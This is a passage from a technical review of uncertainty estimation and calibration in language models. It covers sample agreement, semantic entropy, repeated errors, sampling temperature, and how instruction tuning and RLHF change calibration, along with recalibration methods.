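Lyu and colleagues drew 40 samples per question at a temperature of 0.4 on nine datasets, which included school maths, planning and questions that require several facts. They used five prompting styles, four of which asked for some form of reasoning before the answer. The table gives the average Brier score, where lower is better. The last column gives the best result from methods that do not compare samples. The best such method was length-normalised likelihood for the LLaMA models, P(True) for OpenAI's Codex, and stated confidence for the other two.

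| Model | Top share | Gap between top two | Entropy score | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.232 | 0.235 | 0.241 | 0.474 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.154 | 0.165 | 0.182 | 0.252 |
| Codex | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.175 | 0.179 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.221 | 0.207 | 0.205 | 0.271 |
| GPT-4 | 0.119 | 0.114 | 0.116 | 0.154 |

Agreement clearly beat the alternatives, but likelihood was a weak baseline. Lyu and colleagues averaged it over every token of the output, and in a chain of thought most of those tokens belong to the reasoning rather than the answer. For LLaMA-7B, likelihood had a far worse Brier score than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would get, and even agreement was only slightly better than 0.25.

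The top share worked best for LLaMA and Codex, while the gap and the entropy score worked slightly better for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. This may be because those two scores are usually lower than the top share, which helps when a model's answers agree with each other more often than they are correct.

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that writing out reasoning improves calibration, since it lowered the Brier score of every model except LLaMA-7B. But the Brier score also rewards accuracy, so reasoning could improve the score while worsening calibration. For example, a model that is 60% confident and 60% right scores 0.24, while one that is 80% confident and 95% right scores 0.07 despite being 15 points underconfident. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that a chain of thought made calibrated base models underconfident.

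### Semantic entropy

Matching answers exactly works for numbers and short names, but two sentences with the same meaning rarely match word for word. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy for answers written as sentences. The method has four steps.

First, the model generates several answers to the question, and the software records the likelihood of each.

Second, a smaller network groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that each must be true whenever the other is. The network takes the question as input along with each answer, because "Paris" on its own is not a statement and cannot entail anything. Each new answer needs to be compared with only one member of each existing cluster.

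Third, the method adds up the likelihoods in each cluster c to get the probability of its meaning, p(c).

Finally, it computes the entropy over meanings:

semantic entropy = −Σ_c p(c) ln p(c)

Suppose a model answers a question about the capital of France with "Paris" with probability 0.4, "It's Paris" with 0.3 and "Rome" with 0.3. The entropy over the three strings is

−0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 1.09 nats

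The first two strings form one cluster with probability 0.7, so the entropy over meanings is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61 nats

The difference of 0.48 nats is uncertainty about wording, which doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

Samples rarely cover every possible answer, so the entropy in the last step has to be estimated. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln p(c) over the clusters they found, giving each cluster equal weight. In the example this gives 0.78 rather than 0.61, because the rarer meaning counts as much as the common one. *Semantically Diverse Language Generation for Uncertainty Estimation in Language Models* (Aichberger, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2024) criticises this estimator and reports better results from weighting each cluster by its probability. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024)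 also weights the clusters, after rescaling their probabilities to sum to 1.

Farquhar and colleagues added a discrete variant for models that return only text, which replaces p(c) with the share of samples in the cluster. Seven samples for Paris and three for Rome give 0.61 nats again, but another set of ten might split eight to two and give 0.50. In their tests, the discrete variant performed about as well as the version that uses likelihoods.

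### Tests of semantic entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested OPT base models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and as many from CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a given passage. They counted an answer as correct if it overlapped enough with the reference answer. With ten samples per question, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA for the largest model. It outperformed predictive entropy, with or without length normalisation, and a measure of word overlap between samples. It also outperformed P(True) by a wide margin, though Kuhn and colleagues had to use a smaller model and fewer examples in the prompt than Kadavath and colleagues had.

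Much of the method's predictive power comes from the number of distinct meanings among the samples. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 1.9 meanings when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Counting them gave an AUROC of 0.79, close to the full method's 0.83. On CoQA, the count gave only 0.66, so the probabilities mattered more there.

Farquhar and colleagues ran a broader test on six instruct models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models answered in full sentences and without supporting passages. The five datasets covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and elementary maths, with 400 test questions from each. Ten samples at temperature 1 supplied the entropy, and the answer they marked was a separate sample at a temperature of 0.1. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the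 AUROC was:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True), with solved examples | 0.698 |
| Length-normalised predictive entropy | 0.691 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activations | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size, while P(True) seemed to improve with size. The classifier needed marked answers for training and did worse when they came from a different dataset. Semantic entropy's lead is more impressive because it needs no marked answers.

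Neither test included the likelihood of the greedy answer, which requires generating only one answer and slightly outperformed a form of semantic entropy in the previous section's comparison. The two papers therefore show that grouping by meaning improves an entropy computed from samples, but they don't show that sampling is necessary.

Both papers report only discrimination. Kuhn and colleagues argue that calibration measures such as the Brier score are unsuitable for free-form answers, because calculating them would require the probability of every possible wording of the correct answer. But the share of samples in a cluster estimates the probability of a meaning without a list of its wordings, and Nakkiran and colleagues later used that share to measure calibration.

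### Mistakes in clustering, and softer measures

The entailment network makes mistakes. Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 of its decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were correct on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 instead, after finding that it agreed well with human raters.

People can also find it hard to judge whether two answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues asked Llama 2 when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some samples gave 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate clusters and wrongly flagged the answer as doubtful. A historian might want these answers kept apart, but most people asking the question would treat them as the same.

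In 2023, Lin and others proposed replacing the yes-or-no decision with a degree of similarity. They treated the samples as points in a graph, with each link weighted by the similarity between two answers. Suppose two samples give the full date, one gives the year, and the similarity between date and year is 0.8. The degree measure scores each answer by its average similarity to all three samples, including itself, which is 0.93 for the full date and 0.87 for the year. The uncertainty for the question is one minus the average score across the three samples, or 0.09. Unlike semantic entropy, the degree measure scores each answer as well as the question.

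Another of their measures generalises the number of clusters. It is calculated from the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes how strongly the points connect. When every similarity is either 0 or 1, the measure equals the number of distinct meanings. In the example it is about 1.1, while strict clustering finds two clusters.

Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and others introduced in 2024, does something similar for the entropy. It puts the similarities into a matrix K, scaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and computes the entropy of the matrix's eigenvalues λ:

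kernel language entropy = −Σ_i λ_i ln λ_i

If the similarity between date and year were 0, the result would be 0.64, the same as discrete semantic entropy with two clusters. At 0.8 it is 0.30, and at 1 it is 0. K must have no negative eigenvalues, but an arbitrary table of similarities might have some, so the published method builds K to avoid them.

These measures make uncertainty less sensitive to a single doubtful decision, but they still depend on the network that rates the similarities. If it rates "1 October 1998" and "1 October 1997" as nearly identical, the measures will barely reflect a serious disagreement. The results are also less like probabilities than vote shares are. A degree of 0.93 means that the other samples are similar to an answer, but the method does not ensure that such answers are right 93% of the time.

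### Longer texts

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and others introduced in 2023, scores a passage one sentence at a time, because two biographies of the same person will differ as a whole even if every statement in both is true. The model writes several more passages from the same prompt, and a checker, either an entailment network or another language model, compares each sentence of the original with each new passage. If three of four new passages contradict a sentence, its uncertainty score is 0.75.

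A faster version of the idea only counts words. One module of a later system, *SelfCheck-Eval*, estimates the probability of each word in the original from its frequency across all the passages, including the original. It counts words with very similar meanings together and adds one to every count so that no word has a probability of zero. Suppose the passages contain 500 words in total, 150 of them distinct. A birthplace that appears five times has a probability of 6/650, which gives a negative log of 4.7. One that appears only once, in the original, has a probability of 2/650 and a negative log of 5.8. However, an unusual word in a true sentence will also look suspicious.

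Passages can also differ because they cover different facts. One biography may describe a person's family while another describes their career, leaving a checker with nothing to compare. Farquhar and colleagues avoid this by having a language model split the text into claims and write questions that each claim would answer. The original model then answers each question three more times. The method computes discrete semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim, then averages the results across the claim's questions to score the claim.

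They tested this on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have a Wikipedia page but little other coverage online. On the 150 claims they marked by hand, the method had a higher AUROC than both P(True) and asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. The size of the advantage is uncertain because the sample included so few people and claims from the same biography may well be right or wrong together.

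### Errors repeated in every sample

The main objection to the design is that a model can give the same wrong answer every time. If it has learned a common misconception, all ten samples may repeat it, and the entropy will be zero.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this limit and claim to detect only confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary with the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes names the right variant of a protein and sometimes the wrong one. But their tests counted errors of every kind, and semantic entropy still did better than a classifier that can in principle detect errors a model has learned consistently. They take this as evidence that confabulations made up a large part of the mistakes.

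*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied the repeated errors separately. It counted an error as repeated if the greedy answer was wrong and all 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 had the same meaning as that answer. Among instruct models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer other errors but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. For example, if repeated errors remain at 8% of questions while other errors fall from 32% to 12%, repeated errors rise from a fifth of all errors to two fifths. This suggests that the errors that remain in better models will be harder to detect by sampling.

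They then measured how well several methods separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the range of AUROC across four instruct models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets, TriviaQA and SciQ. A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations.

| Method | Errors that vary | Repeated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
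| Token probabilities | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Probe on the same model | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| Probe on the same model and a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

The collapse of semantic entropy follows largely from the definition. If every error in the test has an entropy of zero, no correct answer can have a lower entropy, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. The few values above 0.5 are presumably due to differences between the samples or clusters used in the test and those used in the definition. The decline of the other methods is more informative because the definition didn't require it. P(True) dropped too, but usually kept some ability to recognise these errors.

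This supports combining agreement with self-assessment, as Chen and Mueller proposed in 2023. Their confidence is a weighted average:

confidence = β × agreement with other samples + (1 − β) × self-assessment

An entailment network helps measure the agreement between the sampled answers. For the self-assessment, the model chooses whether its answer is correct, incorrect or uncertain, and these choices count as 1, 0 and 0.5. The method therefore needs only the model's text output. The confidence is a weighted average of the two scores, where β is the weight on agreement. If β is 0.7, a unanimous answer that the model then rejects gets a confidence of 0.7 instead of 1. But if the model gives the same wrong answer every time and then judges it correct, the confidence is still 1.

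A second model offers more independent evidence. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B had made a repeated error. They therefore had a second model read the first model's answer and trained a probe on the second model's activations as well. This improved detection in every case, but some of the gain came from the second model's size. When Qwen2.5-72B checked answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the combination that performed best on the validation data used none of the smaller model's activations. Two 3-billion-parameter models raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 and 0.845, so using a different model does seem to have some value. The method needs marked answers for training and access to both models' activations.

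Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty*, measure a model's uncertainty by how much its rankings of its own solutions vary. In one of their examples, five solutions all reach the same wrong answer, 20, but the model ranks one of them first in one trial and last in another. In each trial, the model compares four random pairs of the five solutions, and a statistical model turns its choices into a ranking.

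Adding this signal to answer entropy often helped on maths, but usually only slightly. On HotpotQA, which mostly tests factual recall, adding it reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's score for selective answering from 0.839 to 0.742. The test also favoured answer entropy, because a question counted as reliable only if all five samples were right, and when samples disagree, at least one must be wrong. The extra signal could therefore help mainly on questions where all five samples gave the same wrong answer, and the overall scores don't measure its performance on those questions separately.

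Repeated errors damage discrimination more than calibration. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TrAC*, found that in reasoning models, 243 of 7,485 answers with eight unanimous samples were wrong. Agreement alone cannot distinguish those 243 from the correct answers. But assigning a confidence of 100% to all 7,485 would overstate their accuracy by only 3 points, which would add little to ECE. The effect of repeated errors on a model's calibration depends on the share of unanimous answers that are right, which Tan and colleagues did not set out to measure.

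### Temperature

Agreement depends on the sampling temperature as well as on the model. Suppose the next token determines which of two answers the model gives, and the model assigns them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the first answer makes up 84% of the samples, and at 0.4, which Lyu and colleagues used, it makes up 89%. If the model is calibrated at temperature 1, it will look overconfident by 14 points at 0.5 and by 19 points at 0.4.

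Temperature also affects how many errors are repeated. A wrong answer with a probability of 0.8 at temperature 1 has only a 4% chance of appearing in all 15 samples. At temperature 0.5, which Tan and colleagues used, its probability rises to 0.94 and its chance of appearing in all 15 rises to 40%. Some of the errors they classify as repeated would therefore vary at a higher temperature.

Discrimination is less sensitive to temperature, because changing it moves the scores for all questions in a similar way. Kuhn and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.5 gave the highest AUROC on TriviaQA. Lower temperatures made the samples too similar, and higher ones made too many of them wrong. Farquhar and colleagues used temperature 1 and found that the sampling settings had little effect. They also excluded the least probable tokens at each step, which, like a lower temperature, concentrates the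 samples on the more likely answers.

### The number of samples and its cost

With few samples, agreement is a coarse score. With three, the most common answer's share can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1, and if a model gives two answers with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, all three samples will agree 37% of the time. Cole and colleagues found that the AUROC of repetition on Natural Questions rose from 0.789 with three samples to 0.811 with five, 0.826 with eight and 0.830 with ten. Its ECE fell from 0.155 with three samples to 0.099 with eight, and was 0.103 with ten. Lyu and colleagues saw notable improvements with as few as three to five samples. Kuhn and colleagues say that fewer than 20 are often enough.

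Each sample takes as much computation to generate as an ordinary answer. In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, average AUROC increased from 0.765 with two samples to 0.855 with four and 0.878 with eight, so the second doubling improved it much less than the first. Hardware can generate samples in parallel, which shortens the wait. On one 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, eight samples took 2.4 times as long as one, though the computer still had to generate eight complete chains of thought.

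Grouping the answers takes less computation than sampling them. Ten answers form 45 pairs, and each pair needs an entailment check in both directions. Kuhn and colleagues argue that this takes little computation because their entailment network is much smaller than the language model, and because answers that match an existing cluster need few comparisons. Long texts take more computation, since the method of Farquhar and colleagues requires several extra answers for every claim.

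Aichberger and colleagues try to get more information from each sample. Ordinary sampling finds alternative meanings by chance, and a meaning with a probability of 0.05 has a 60% chance of not appearing in ten samples. Their method starts with one answer and looks for words that would change its meaning if replaced. In "Albert Einstein proposed the theory of relativity", replacing "proposed" with "introduced" doesn't change the meaning, but replacing "Einstein" does.

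The method finds such words by giving an entailment network the answer as both of the texts it compares, then calculating which word changes would shift the network's output from entailment towards contradiction. It then chooses replacements that are also fairly likely under the language model, which continues the sentence from there.

This procedure produces unusual answers too often, so each sample needs a weight equal to its probability under the language model divided by its probability under the new procedure. If Rome has a probability of 0.3 under the model but makes up half the new samples, each Rome sample has a weight of 0.6, and Rome's weighted share is again 0.3. Aichberger and colleagues report that the method consistently outperformed earlier ones on question answering and used the least computation.

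The method requires token probabilities, so it doesn't work with interfaces that return only text. It also can't correct an error that the model repeats. It may find the right answer as an alternative, but if the model gives that answer almost no probability, the answer's weight will be close to zero and the estimated uncertainty will stay low.

### What the spread of answers measures

Drawing more samples gives a better estimate of the model's distribution of answers but doesn't bring that distribution closer to the truth. Suppose a model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia with a probability of 0.9. Ten samples will contain about nine such answers, and a thousand will contain about 900. The larger sample gives a far more precise estimate of the model's probability, but both samples are equally misleading about the chance of error.

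If 90% of a model's samples agree on an answer, that answer has a 10% chance of being wrong only if the model is calibrated at that level. Nakkiran and colleagues give theoretical reasons to expect such calibration from base models that answer directly and are sampled at temperature 1, but their argument doesn't cover lower temperatures.

To show that reasoning training changed calibration, researchers need a baseline that uses the same questions, temperature, number of samples and rule for matching answers. Otherwise the comparison may only reflect differences in how they sampled.

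## Comparisons of models before and after instruction tuning and human feedback

Many of the instruct models described so far were overconfident, but comparing them with unrelated base models mixes the effect of training with the effects of size, design and data. To isolate the effect of a training stage, researchers test the same model before and after it, which keeps the architecture and pre-training data the same. If the questions, prompts and scoring also stay the same, any change larger than chance must come from that stage.

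In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured calibration during pre-training. They tested Pythia, a family of base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters and 154 published checkpoints for each size. When the 1.4-billion-parameter model predicted the next token of ordinary text, its ECE fell early in training and stayed low while its accuracy kept rising, so a partly trained model can already be well calibrated. On MMLU, larger models had lower ECE even though every size was barely more accurate than random guessing. The larger models were also less confident, which is appropriate for models that can't answer the questions.

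### Two early results on human feedback

The best-known comparison of later training stages is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI measured calibration on part of MMLU, using the probabilities of the letters A to D. The base model's ECE was 0.007, which is close to perfect, but it rose to 0.074 after post-training, which included RLHF. The model is unlikely to have become less calibrated because it lost knowledge, since the two versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice questions from exams written for people.

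The figure of 0.074 probably understates the overconfidence, because OpenAI's chart includes the probabilities of all four options. Suppose a model gives its top option 95%, is right 80% of the time and splits the other 5% evenly among the remaining options. The gap between probability and accuracy is 15 points for the top option but only 5 for each of the others, so the average over all four is 7.5, half the top option's gap. If the post-trained GPT-4 was overconfident throughout, its chosen answers may have had an ECE of around 0.15. OpenAI didn't publish the number of questions. It also didn't publish a result for supervised fine-tuning alone, so these figures don't show which part of post-training worsened calibration.

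Overconfidence can also differ greatly between models from the same developer. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that when GPT-4 gave an answer to a practice question for the US medical licensing exam a probability of about 0.96, the answer was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models that they had trained from their own base models, using RLHF, to be helpful and harmless. Calibration looked very poor on three evaluations, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on all three. They also pointed to earlier work on gender bias, in which RLHF models scored much like a base model at a lower temperature. Both results suggest that RLHF had mostly sharpened the base model's probabilities without changing their order. Kadavath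 and colleagues reported the calibration results only in charts, without ECE values, and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature can't correct.

### Damage from instruction tuning

Zhu and colleagues separated the two stages that OpenAI had combined. They fine-tuned Meta's base model LLaMA-7B on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model had generated from 175 human-written examples, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. Both sets were cut to the same size, and training ran for three passes through the data. The researchers then measured ECE on three tasks: predicting the next token of ordinary text, predicting the first token of a name in a Wikipedia article, and answering MMLU questions.

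Instruction tuning generally made calibration worse on all three tasks, while accuracy stayed fairly stable. Training on Alpaca worsened calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, and in almost every case calibration got worse with further training. After one epoch on OpenAssistant, the model was better calibrated on MMLU than the original LLaMA, but its calibration then deteriorated quickly. Calibration worsened less when only a LoRA adapter was trained instead of all the weights, and further epochs often raised ECE by only about 0.001.

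These results can be reconciled with the theory of Nakkiran and colleagues, which allows supervised fine-tuning to preserve calibration because it minimises log loss. A low loss on a small instruction set doesn't ensure a low loss on other text, and several passes through the same data can cause the overfitting that Guo and colleagues blamed for overconfidence in image classifiers. The rapid decline after the first epoch on OpenAssistant fits this explanation.

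Zhu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca did more harm because its responses are less varied, though they call this a presumption based mostly on intuition. The datasets also differ in whether a person or a model wrote the responses, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of variety.

A larger pair of models shows a similar effect. On MMLU, with five examples in the prompt, the 33-billion-parameter version of the first LLaMA answered 58% of questions correctly, with an average confidence of 58%. Vicuna, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned on conversations that users had shared, answered 59% correctly, but its average confidence was 76%. Its developers used no preference training, so RLHF can't have caused the increase.

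*Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) compared models that accept images as well as text and found no consistent change in calibration after fine-tuning.

### Why RLHF seemed harmless in one experiment

Zhu and colleagues then trained the Alpaca model further by reinforcement learning and were surprised that its ECE hardly changed. This contradicts the GPT-4 result less directly than it seems to, because the two comparisons used different baselines. OpenAI compared its final model with the base model, while Zhu and colleagues compared theirs with an instruct model whose calibration was already worse than the base model's. The two results agree if supervised fine-tuning caused most of GPT-4's loss of calibration.

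The reinforcement learning was also mild, training only a LoRA adapter and limiting responses to 128 tokens. The researchers had already found that LoRA protects calibration during instruction tuning, so the lack of further damage may be due to LoRA rather than anything about RLHF. The reward model learned from GPT-4's rankings of responses from three language models, not from human feedback.

Under either explanation, there is still evidence that preference training harms calibration. Kadavath and colleagues started from base models and found poor calibration after RLHF, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that the calibration of the Mistral model they tested got much worse when DPO followed supervised fine-tuning. Both stages can probably harm calibration, by an amount that depends on the data and on how much training changes the model.

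### How rewards concentrate probability

Kadavath and colleagues attribute the damage to a tendency of reinforcement learning to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviour that earns the most reward. How far the collapse goes depends on the strength of the penalty for moving away from the earlier model. If β is the weight of the penalty, the model that best balances reward against penalty gives each response y the probability

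p_new(y) ∝ p_old(y) × exp( r(y) / β )

where r(y) is the reward and ∝ means that the probabilities still need rescaling to sum to 1. DPO aims for the same optimum.

Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that the odds of people preferring one response to another equal the exponential of the difference in reward. If 70% of people prefer response A to response B, the difference is ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose the earlier model gave A and B equal probability. If the penalty for departing from that model has weight β = 1, the new model gives A 70% of the two responses' combined probability, matching the share of people who prefer it. With a weaker penalty of β = 0.1, the odds become (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1, and A gets 99.98%.

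Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this excess "preference collapse". They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. The overconfidence they measured in preference-trained models fits this account but doesn't establish the cause, since those models also went through supervised fine-tuning.

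### When one temperature is enough

By the same formula, temperature scaling can reverse the effect of training if rewards rise in proportion to the earlier model's log-probabilities, because training then raises every probability to the same power. For example, a base model might give four options probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Raising these to the power 2.5 and rescaling gives 0.92, 0.06, 0.01 and 0.01. A temperature of 2.5 then restores the original probabilities exactly. If RLHF acted roughly like this, one would expect the repair that Kadavath and colleagues found.

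A single temperature can't correct sharpening that varies from question to question. Suppose a base model is 70% confident, and 70% right, on two kinds of question with two options each. Training raises the probabilities to the power 1.5 on the first kind and to the power 4 on the second, so confidence becomes 78% and 97%. A temperature of 2.5 changes these to 62% and 80%. Average confidence is now 71%, close to the 70% accuracy, but the model is underconfident on the first kind and overconfident on the second.

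Rewards can also change which answer ranks first, for instance by favouring a style, and temperature scaling cannot restore the original order. It also cannot recover differences lost from the reported probabilities, since a reported probability of exactly 1 stays at 1 at any temperature. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) found a raw confidence of 1.0 on 22.7% of MMLU questions for GPT-4o and 45.7% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

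Xiao and colleagues tested temperature scaling and their own fine-tuning method on four instruct models. They trained these methods on 3,000 questions from MMLU, OpenBookQA and MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions. They then tested the results on other questions from the same sources and on the harder part of ARC, which they did not use for training. The table gives the ECE of the chosen option, with their fine-tuning method in the last column of each group.

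| Model | Same sources: before / temperature / fine-tuning | ARC: before / temperature / fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.195 / 0.113 / 0.024 | 0.121 / 0.068 / 0.069 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 0.060 / 0.038 | 0.085 / 0.022 / 0.033 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 / 0.067 / 0.054 | 0.133 / 0.116 / 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 0.080 / 0.065 | 0.132 / 0.099 / 0.042 |

When the test questions came from the same sources as those used for fitting, a single temperature reduced ECE by 42% to 60%. On ARC, the reduction was 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo 2. A single temperature can remove much of the calibration error, but the amount depends on the model and on how closely the test questions resemble those used for fitting. Xiao and colleagues list Vicuna as an RLHF model, but its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning, so its results are better evidence about supervised fine-tuning than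 about RLHF.

### Repairs beyond a single temperature

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, let the temperature vary. They added one transformer layer that reads the model's internal state and outputs a temperature for each token. To train it, they used general instructions with responses from GPT-4, not questions from the tests. When the model's most probable token matched the response, the layer minimised the usual log loss. When it didn't match, the layer learned to spread the probability evenly over the vocabulary. ECE fell in every case:

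| Model | Test | Before | One temperature | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.298 | 0.270 | 0.125 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.221 | 0.187 | 0.069 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.507 | 0.492 | 0.197 |
| Qwen-7b-Chat | MMLU | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.050 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.254 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.372 | 0.313 | 0.165 |
| Llama-2-13b-Chat | MMLU | 0.228 | 0.175 | 0.092 |
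| | TriviaQA | 0.150 | 0.065 | 0.061 |
| | TruthfulQA | 0.484 | 0.443 | 0.192 |

Using a single temperature improved calibration much less here than in the tests of Xiao and colleagues, probably because Xie and colleagues fitted it to long general responses. Most tokens in such responses don't state an answer, so the temperature that works best for them may not work best for the letter of a multiple-choice option.

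The variable temperature wasn't the main source of the improvement either. For Llama-2-7b-Chat on MMLU, the extra layer reached an ECE of 0.226 with ordinary log loss for all tokens. Changing the target for wrong tokens reduced this to 0.125. Giving wrong tokens more weight reduced it further, to 0.113, but Xie and colleagues kept the lower weight because TriviaQA results had started to get worse. Using test results to choose the weight probably makes the published figures somewhat optimistic.

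Lower ECE also didn't always make the confidence useful. On TruthfulQA, the repaired Llama-2-7b-Chat was right 32% of the time and had a Brier score of 0.264. Assigning 32% confidence to every answer would have given a better score of 0.218.

Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned each model with a LoRA adapter, using log loss on the letter of the correct option. This gave the lowest ECE on familiar sources for all four models. On ARC it was clearly better than a single temperature for OLMo 2 and Mistral, about equal for Tülu 3 and slightly worse for Vicuna. In head-to-head comparisons of general responses, with GPT-4 as the judge, the recalibrated models did about as well as the originals overall, so recalibration didn't seem to undo the preference training.

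A second version also trained on the text of the questions and penalised calibration error directly. It raised Tülu 3's accuracy on familiar sources from 62% to 83%, with an ECE of 0.090, but accuracy on ARC rose only from 78% to 80%. Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE by a theory in which perfect calibration is impossible above a certain accuracy. This limit can't apply to confidence scores in general, because a model that assigns its overall accuracy to every answer is perfectly calibrated at any level of accuracy. The conflict between accuracy and calibration more likely comes from the training method. When Xiao and colleagues trained on the calibration penalty alone, the model moved towards random guessing, with almost no calibration error and 25% accuracy.

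All these repairs need marked answers or reference responses. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) proposes using a base model as the reference instead. The method chooses the temperature that brings the instruct model's confidence closest to the base model's, using only unmarked questions on which both models choose the same option. The two models are equally accurate on those questions, so a calibrated base model's confidence is the right target for the instruct model. When they choose differently, the base model's confidence is in another answer, and matching it would push the temperature too high.

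The base model used as the reference can come from a different model family. With Gemma-3-12B as the reference, the ECE of DeepSeek-V3 on MedMCQA was 6.7% after this recalibration, compared with 4.4% for Gemma's own answers. The method depends on the base model being well calibrated, so any error in the base model's confidence carries over. Questions on which the two models agree are also likely to be easier than the rest, so a temperature fitted to them may not suit the harder ones.

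For models available only through an interface, *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* transforms the raw confidences and fits a curve to answers marked right or wrong. On new questions, GPT-4o's ECE was at most 4.8% on every benchmark, and the average over all models was below 5% on most benchmarks. But the curve gives the same confidence to every answer with a raw confidence of 1.0, which includes nearly half of GPT-4o mini's answers on MMLU. Even when the fitted confidences are well calibrated, they can't distinguish the right answers in this group from the wrong ones.

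### Stated confidence

When token probabilities are misleading or hidden, researchers can instead ask the model for its confidence. Lin and others trained language models in 2022 to express their confidence about arithmetic in words, as Kadavath and colleagues describe. Kadavath and colleagues tried something similar for P(IK), training models to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage in steps of ten. They hoped that examples in the prompt would then help on unfamiliar tasks, but early experiments showed no major gains, and they used a separate output layer instead.

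Instruct models can state their confidence in an answer without special training. In 2023, Tian and others tested this on ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude with questions from TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA. The confidences these RLHF models stated were typically better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, often with about half the ECE.

Halving a model's calibration error can still leave a large error, and it doesn't require the model to know better which of its answers are right. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and gives the same answer in every sample, so its sampled confidence is 100%. If it states 90% confidence for every answer, ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.10, though neither score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. Xiong and others later found that models are overconfident when they state their confidence. This is therefore compatible with the results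 of Tian and others, who compared stated confidence with another confidence score, while Xiong and others compared it with accuracy.

Stated confidence doesn't always outperform token probabilities. In a test on TriviaQA, *Influences on LLM Calibration* (2025) reports an ECE of 0.369 for stated percentages and 0.323 for token probabilities, with AUROCs of 0.616 and 0.712. The advantage Tian and others found for stated confidence may depend on how badly training has distorted a model's probabilities, and on whether experimenters read those probabilities directly or estimate them from samples.

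Question difficulty also matters. *REHEARSE* (2025), which proposes a method for improving stated confidence, includes uncorrected results. In one setting, accuracy was 32.8%, with an ECE of 0.570 and an AUROC of 0.507. The scores barely separated right answers from wrong ones, and if the model was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence was about 90%. In another setting, accuracy was 93.5% and ECE was only 0.011, so average confidence was within about a point of accuracy. A model that habitually states roughly 90% confidence would produce both results, appearing very well calibrated on easy questions and severely overconfident on hard ones. DeepSeek-V3's poor calibration on AIME problems fits the same pattern.

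A low ECE for stated confidence on easy questions is weak evidence that a model can judge whether its answers are correct. A test is more informative if it includes hard questions and reports AUROC alongside ECE. Stated confidence also can't be compared directly before and after instruction tuning, because base models don't reliably state their confidence when asked.

### What else changes between stages

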